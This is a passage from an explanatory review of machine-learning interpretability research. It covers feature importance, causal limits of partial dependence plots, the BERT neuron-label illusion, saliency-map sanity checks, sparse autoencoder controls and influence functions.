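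As an easier check, Allen and colleagues suggest training several families of models and seeing whether the interpretations agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but the models may agree because they share a mistake, and nobody knows how many good models the analyst didn't try, so agreement is weaker evidence.

Disagreement between models matters less for some questions than for others. Suppose someone asks Laura's kind of question about the two copies, namely what outcome to expect for a given x₁. The model with weights (1, 0) gives x₁. The model with weights (0, 1) gives the average of x₂ among records with that x₁, which is also x₁. The two models disagree only about records in which the copies differ, and the property descriptor never uses such records. Laura's curves differ because her models are imperfect in different ways, but as the models get closer to the optimal predictor, the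 curves must converge. The analyst still can't learn in this way which of the two copies matters, because the data contain no information about that.

### Tests with a known answer

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports two levels of experiments on simulated data. In the first, the explanation method explains the true formula behind the data, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, instead of a trained model, so any mistake must come from the method. In the second, it explains a random forest, a set of boosted trees or a neural network trained on noisy samples. These models may contain an interaction between inputs that the formula lacks.

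Similarly, *Null importance* (2026) uses the true formula to compare methods on ten invented processes. In one kind of process, the outcome depends on the square of an input, and a second input is a noisy version of that square. If positive and negative values of the first input were equally common, their effects would cancel out, and a straight-line model would make no use of that input. It would rely on the second input, which the true formula doesn't contain.

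Tests with the true formula contain no model error, so a good result in them can't be carried over to a trained model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the whole process from data to conclusion. They compared six learning methods in 48 settings, with 50 simulated datasets for each.

An analyst first has to decide what "important" means, because the true process supports several answers. Let the outcome be Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent, and let Q be a stand-in for Z with a correlation of 0.9. None of the three inputs helps to predict the outcome on its own. If importance means what an input adds once the other two are known, W scores 1, Z scores 0.19 and Q scores 0. Z scores lower than W, although they play identical roles in the formula, because Q can replace most of Z but none of W. An analyst who skips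 this step and asks only which variable matters could therefore get a wrong impression even from a perfect model and unlimited data.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen found that an elastic net did well when the true relationship was a straight line. When the outcome depended only on products of inputs, removing one variable at a time and refitting the elastic net identified only 37% of the variables that mattered. Boosted trees and *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained networks that take the labelled records as context and need no further training, found about 79% to 83%. The elastic net is the easiest of these models to read, but that did not prevent a wrong conclusion about which variables mattered.

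The models that predicted better were usually, but not always, better at identifying which variables mattered. On outcomes that depended only on products, the two foundation models predicted better on average than any of the boosted trees. Yet in one such setting, with 1,000 records and 50 inputs, some of them highly correlated, they found 67% and 57% of the variables with unique information, against 75% for the trees. Choosing the model with the lowest test error is therefore sensible, but that model won't always be the best at identifying the variables that matter. These figures also overstate how well all the methods would do in a real investigation, because the researchers specified how many variables each should pick, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

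### Uncertainty about the link

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2020) argues that scientists can learn about the world from a neural network even if they can't see how it works. As Freiesleben and colleagues summarise the argument, people can gain this knowledge as long as they can assess the *link uncertainty*, meaning how well the model is connected to the phenomenon. On this view, the obstacle is a lack of evidence for that connection.

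The two-copies example supports her. Both models consist of two weights, and anyone can understand them completely, but understanding them doesn't show which input matters in the world. The additive pneumonia model is also readable, but reading it didn't reveal why asthmatic patients died less often.

Laura's confidence intervals cover only part of the link between her model and the world. They rest on the assumption that her records are independent draws from the process she is studying, but the records come from two schools in one region of Portugal in 2005 and 2006. To make a claim about language and mathematics in general, she needs evidence from other schools or background knowledge about why the result should hold there, and she can't get either by analyzing the network.

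Opacity still matters indirectly, because people may not know which link to check unless they can read what a model has learned, as doctors could with the asthma rule.

### Why these associations are not causes

Even with a perfect answer to Laura's question, a school wouldn't know whether tutoring in Portuguese improves mathematics grades. Her network was trained on students whose grades arose in the usual way, and tutoring would change how they arise. Freiesleben and colleagues also mention the harder question of whether a particular non-native speaker would have done better in mathematics if she had received Portuguese tutoring when she was young.

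Suppose that Portuguese grades have no effect on mathematics grades and that study time affects both. Students who study a lot have an expected mathematics grade of 13, and the others have 10.5, whatever their Portuguese grade. Students with good Portuguese grades are more likely to study a lot.

| Portuguese grade | Share with long study hours | Expected mathematics grade |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10.75 |
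| 14 | 60% | 12 |

Laura's curve correctly rises from 10.75 to 12, because students with a 14 in Portuguese get better mathematics grades. But tutoring that raised a student's Portuguese grade from 8 to 14 without affecting her study time would not change her expected mathematics grade.

In this example, the average over the whole school correctly answers the school's question, although it was the wrong answer to Laura's. It is 11.25 at both Portuguese grades, which indicates no effect. This calculation is called a *partial dependence plot*. It gives a causal effect if the model is accurate and the other inputs include everything needed to rule out alternative explanations, but no consequences of the input under study. The example assumes that study time is enough. With real students, ability or a supportive family might affect both grades, and we can't establish from the records alone that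 no such factor is missing.

Fisher and colleagues derive a similar result for model reliance. If the model gives the true average outcome for every combination of inputs, and the treatment is as good as random among patients with the same other characteristics, then the model's reliance on the treatment depends on the treatment's causal effects. But the formula squares these effects, so a treatment that harms everyone can score as high as one that helps everyone. A treatment with an average effect of zero can also score high if it helps some patients and harms others.

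Both results depend on an assumption about causes that must come from outside the model. A school could avoid that assumption by offering tutoring to randomly chosen students and comparing their mathematics grades with everyone else's, which requires no model.

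## Whether a model can be interpreted without its data

Researchers also disagree about whether people can understand a model without data. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability by a model's form and consider it independent of data. But Roscher, Bohn and colleagues write in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) that "to achieve interpretability the data is always involved".

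### What each side means

Roscher and colleagues separate interpretability from *transparency*. An approach is transparent if its designer can describe and justify how it gets parameters from training data and how it produces outputs from new inputs. A neural network's model is transparent because anyone can write down its equations, although designers often choose the size of its layers by trial and error. Roscher and colleagues argue that transparency depends mostly on the method and little on the specific data. They use interpretability to mean making sense of the trained model.

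The dispute is therefore partly about words. When Gambhir and colleagues call Newton's law interpretable whatever the value of G, they mean something close to what Roscher and colleagues call model transparency, and both groups think this property needs no data.

They still disagree about trained networks. Gambhir and colleagues include mechanistic interpretability in their definition and mention inspecting a network's learned kernels (small grids of weights) and activations as ways to interpret it. But the network learned those kernels from training data, and it produces activations only when given an input.

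Suppose a network that predicts hospital deaths contains the unit

max(0, age − b)

The form alone shows that the unit outputs zero up to age b and rises steadily after that, whatever b is. A reader has to look up the value of b, which came from the training records. If it is 130, she also has to know that no patient is older than that to conclude that she can ignore the unit, and the formula doesn't contain that fact.

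Gambhir and colleagues are right about the form. But a trained network and an untrained one with the same layout have the same form, so people who study what training did must be learning about something else. They could reply that their definition takes the parameters as fixed, wherever they came from, and that someone who has the weights no longer needs the records. They could then include trained networks, but they would have to give up the claim that interpretability is about form and not primarily about values. They also classify special parameter values, such as zero, under explainability. By that rule, someone who discovers that a network ignores an input has done explainability, even if she hasn't connected the discovery to any science.

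"Always" is too strong as well. A doctor can read the asthma graph of the additive pneumonia model without any patient's record. Roscher and colleagues themselves list the weights of a linear model as a kind of interpretation, and a person can read those weights without the data used to set them.

### Unit labels that depend on the text

To interpret a large network, people usually need inputs as well as weights. A common way to find out what a unit in a language model does is to run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate the unit most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers in its last layer. They treated each position in that list of numbers as a neuron.

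In a single model, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. In a set of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In a set of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events. In a sample from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the program had chosen the ten.

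| How the program chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| They activated a neuron most | 20 of 25 |
| They scored highest along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| At random | 4 of 29 |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers, so there is no particular reason to expect the network to use it. Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

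Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's representation. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the top ten sentences along any direction tend to resemble one another. It also places the four collections in different regions, so the top ten sentences differ from one collection to the next. Annotators contributed to the illusion too, with one reporting 23 patterns for 40 directions and another reporting 40 patterns for 25 directions.

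Some meanings hold across collections. Within a single collection, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs tested. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

"Neuron 221 responds to questions about songs" is thus true of the Quora questions but not of English in general. The weights determine how the neuron responds to every possible sentence, so it could in principle be described without mentioning a dataset, but nobody could read that description. People instead describe how the neuron behaves on a particular dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing such descriptions on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a more varied dataset and studies only neurons that each predict one particular next word, which should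 behave more consistently. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

An explanation can also depend on the input and hardly at all on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter for an image classifier's output. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures.

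| Method | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation: a gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network | Map stays the same | Map still highlights plausible parts of the image |
| Integrated gradients: gradients added up while the image fades in from a blank one | Map looks similar, but positive and negative scores no longer match | Object is still visible, but many signs change |

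Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can't explain how CT scans relate to diagnoses if it stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random. Maps from guided backpropagation also resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in one of these maps assumes that the network was responding to the bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The choice of images matters because, when a photograph has one prominent object,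 a good map is likely to resemble the output of an edge detector. The experiments show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but not that it does so for ordinary photographs, whose maps stayed the same when the learned weights were replaced with random ones.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features out of many. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model. Others had random weights, either those from before training or new ones drawn to match the mean and spread of the trained weights.

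To score the features, a language model first described each one based on texts that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the feature had been active on marked words in new texts. The scores for trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model new random numbers for every occurrence of every word, so that "papers" looked different each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. The fully trained network produced almost no readable features when its input was inconsistent, even though a network that had learned nothing had produced them from consistent input.

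A simplified calculation from the paper suggests why. Let z be a long list of possible features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and let D turn that list into the input x that the network receives. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, then

x = Dz + noise

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The layer's output still consists of the same few active features z, in new directions given by WD. An autoencoder can find these features in the output even though W contains no knowledge. Real networks also have non-linear steps, which Heap and colleagues studied only in small simulations. The simulations suggest that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open whether this matters more than the preservation of sparse features already in the input.

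A feature can be readable because the text has structure, even if the model has learned nothing. Someone who finds a feature for the word "papers" has learned that the word recurs in the text. She has in effect explained the dataset, and would be wrong to report this as a discovery about the model.

However, features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "tasks", at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Some of these broader features were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with *entropy*, which is low when a feature's activation is concentrated on one word. They stress that they are criticising average scores and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random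 versions of one-layer language models and chess models. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the gap was wider for small models.

### Better controls and causal interventions

A random network is a control for the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version the features' directions were random and fixed, in another the patterns that activate them were, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones:

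| Measure | Restricted | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These controls are less strict than they sound because each still lets the rest of the autoencoder learn from a trained model. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough for the autoencoder to learn a good deal. The results cast more doubt on the measures than on the features.

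Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so what an autoencoder finds in a model depends on how often each feature occurs in the text researchers use.

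The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much text it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for one model with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Even the one trained on the least text reproduced the model's activations nearly as well as the reference. Random starting values probably explain some of the mismatch, because earlier work found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when those values differ.

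Many researchers answer these doubts with interventions, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes as changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on the output. This is better evidence than readability, since a feature can reflect the text without affecting what the model does. But the restricted autoencoders did as well as normal ones on the editing test. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that randomizing the half of the autoencoder that activates features raised the number of features counted as causally important from 328 to 3,040. A high count is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own parts.

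Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies and explain two ways in which an edit can mislead. The first is that an autoencoder never reproduces an activation h exactly, so replacing h with an edited reconstruction also changes whatever the autoencoder missed. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

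h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the features before and after the edit, and D turns features back into activations.

The second problem, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to avoid. In an invented example, a layer holds two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 for English text and 0 for French, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use b, which is 0 for all ordinary text. A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction (1, 1) encodes whether a text is English or French. She takes a French text, with activations (0, 0), and replaces its value along that diagonal with that of an English text, with activations (1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is no longer 0. She concludes that she has found how the model represents language, but her edit changed the output through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text.

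A failed edit can also mislead, because a model may use a feature but still work without it if another part does the same job. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an edit shows the effect of that edit, and that identifying the model's natural computation takes further tests, such as tests of alternative routes. They add that researchers should interpret results relative to the contexts they tested. Interventions therefore still require data, because a researcher has to choose the texts on which to run them.

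By 2026, few of these researchers would accept a high readability score as proof that a feature belongs to the model. They have not settled how much of what autoencoders find in a trained network comes from the network itself.

### Explaining an output by its training examples

*Training-data attribution* explains a model's output by the training examples responsible for it. The direct method is to delete an example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every example behind a large language model. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

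I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the case to explain, and L is the model's loss. The gradient ∇L(z) is the rate at which the loss on z changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives the shift in the weights that would result if z counted slightly less in training. Multiplying that shift by the gradient for z′ gives the change in the loss on z′. A positive score means that removing z would make the model worse on z′.

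In an invented example, a model predicts the same length of stay for every hospital patient. Three training patients stayed 2, 4 and 12 days. With the loss ½(prediction − actual)², training sets the prediction to their average, 6. A new patient stays 10 days. H is 1 here, so the influence of a training patient who stayed z days is (6 − 10)(6 − z). Dividing this by 3, the number of training patients, estimates the effect of removing that patient.

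| Patient removed | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| 4 days | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| 12 days | +8.0 | +16.5 |

The estimates correctly identify the 12-day patient as the only one who helped. Their sizes are inaccurate because the formula assumes a tiny change, and deleting one of three patients is a large change.

Deleting one example among billions hardly changes a language model, but language models violate the formula's other assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train for that long. H is also far too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. Even the exact effect of deleting one example can be the wrong thing to measure. If a hundred documents state the same fact, deleting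 any one of them may change nothing, although together they taught the model the fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the right training examples. They removed every sentence with a given property, such as the use of reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), from the training text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the reduced text, and kept the test cases that only the first model got right. They then checked whether the first model's influence scores identified the sentences missing from the second model's text. They used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and tested four grammatical phenomena as well as facts such as the capital of Poland.

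The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but not all of them had the property itself. The number that had it, and the way the others were relevant, varied with the property, the size of the model and the method used to approximate H.

A training sentence may be correctly ranked as influential even if it lacks the property being studied. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. Ruis and colleagues (2025) found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases, but here too, the document that states a fact most clearly may not be the one that taught it to the model. Retraining could settle such cases, but it takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies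 influence functions to grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions this way.

Training-data attribution uses training data to explain a model's output, while in dataset explanation, the data are what is being explained. Both involve a model and a dataset, so saying that an interpretation "involves data" doesn't specify which of the two someone is doing. The same attribution scores can serve both purposes. A developer can use them to explain why a model gave a wrong answer, or to learn about the dataset by searching for training examples that harm many answers, so they can be deleted.

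This kind of explanation also conflicts most directly with the claim that interpretability is independent of data. Someone who has only the weights can't produce it, because the formula needs the training examples. Gambhir and colleagues mention the training procedure in their definition, but they would still have to exclude this kind of explanation from interpretability or drop the word "entirely".

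### Reading the weights alone

A researcher can interpret part of a language model using only its weights and no text. Multiplying a feature's direction by the table of weights that produces the output gives each word a score for how much the feature directly raises or lowers its likelihood. This method leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, present a method for interpreting autoencoder features from weights, without activation data. They argue that the usual approach wrongly assumes every feature has a meaning that people can put into words, when some may have only a computational role. Using their method, they found regular patterns across the layers of the language models Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. For example, features in the middle layers are the most involved in attention, the mechanism that moves information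 between words. Features with a clear meaning have a U-shaped distribution across layers in models that use the same table of weights to read words in and write them out. The pattern splits in models that use two tables.

These findings describe how kinds of features are distributed, and they fall far short of explaining how the model produces a particular answer. This work also depends on data in two ways. The autoencoders learned their features from activations on text, so which features there are to interpret depends on a dataset. Liu and Deng also check their causal claims by switching features off, which affects the output only when someone runs the model on an input. Weights can show what a feature would do if it were active, but they don't show whether any real input activates it, as with the unit that activates only for a patient over 130.
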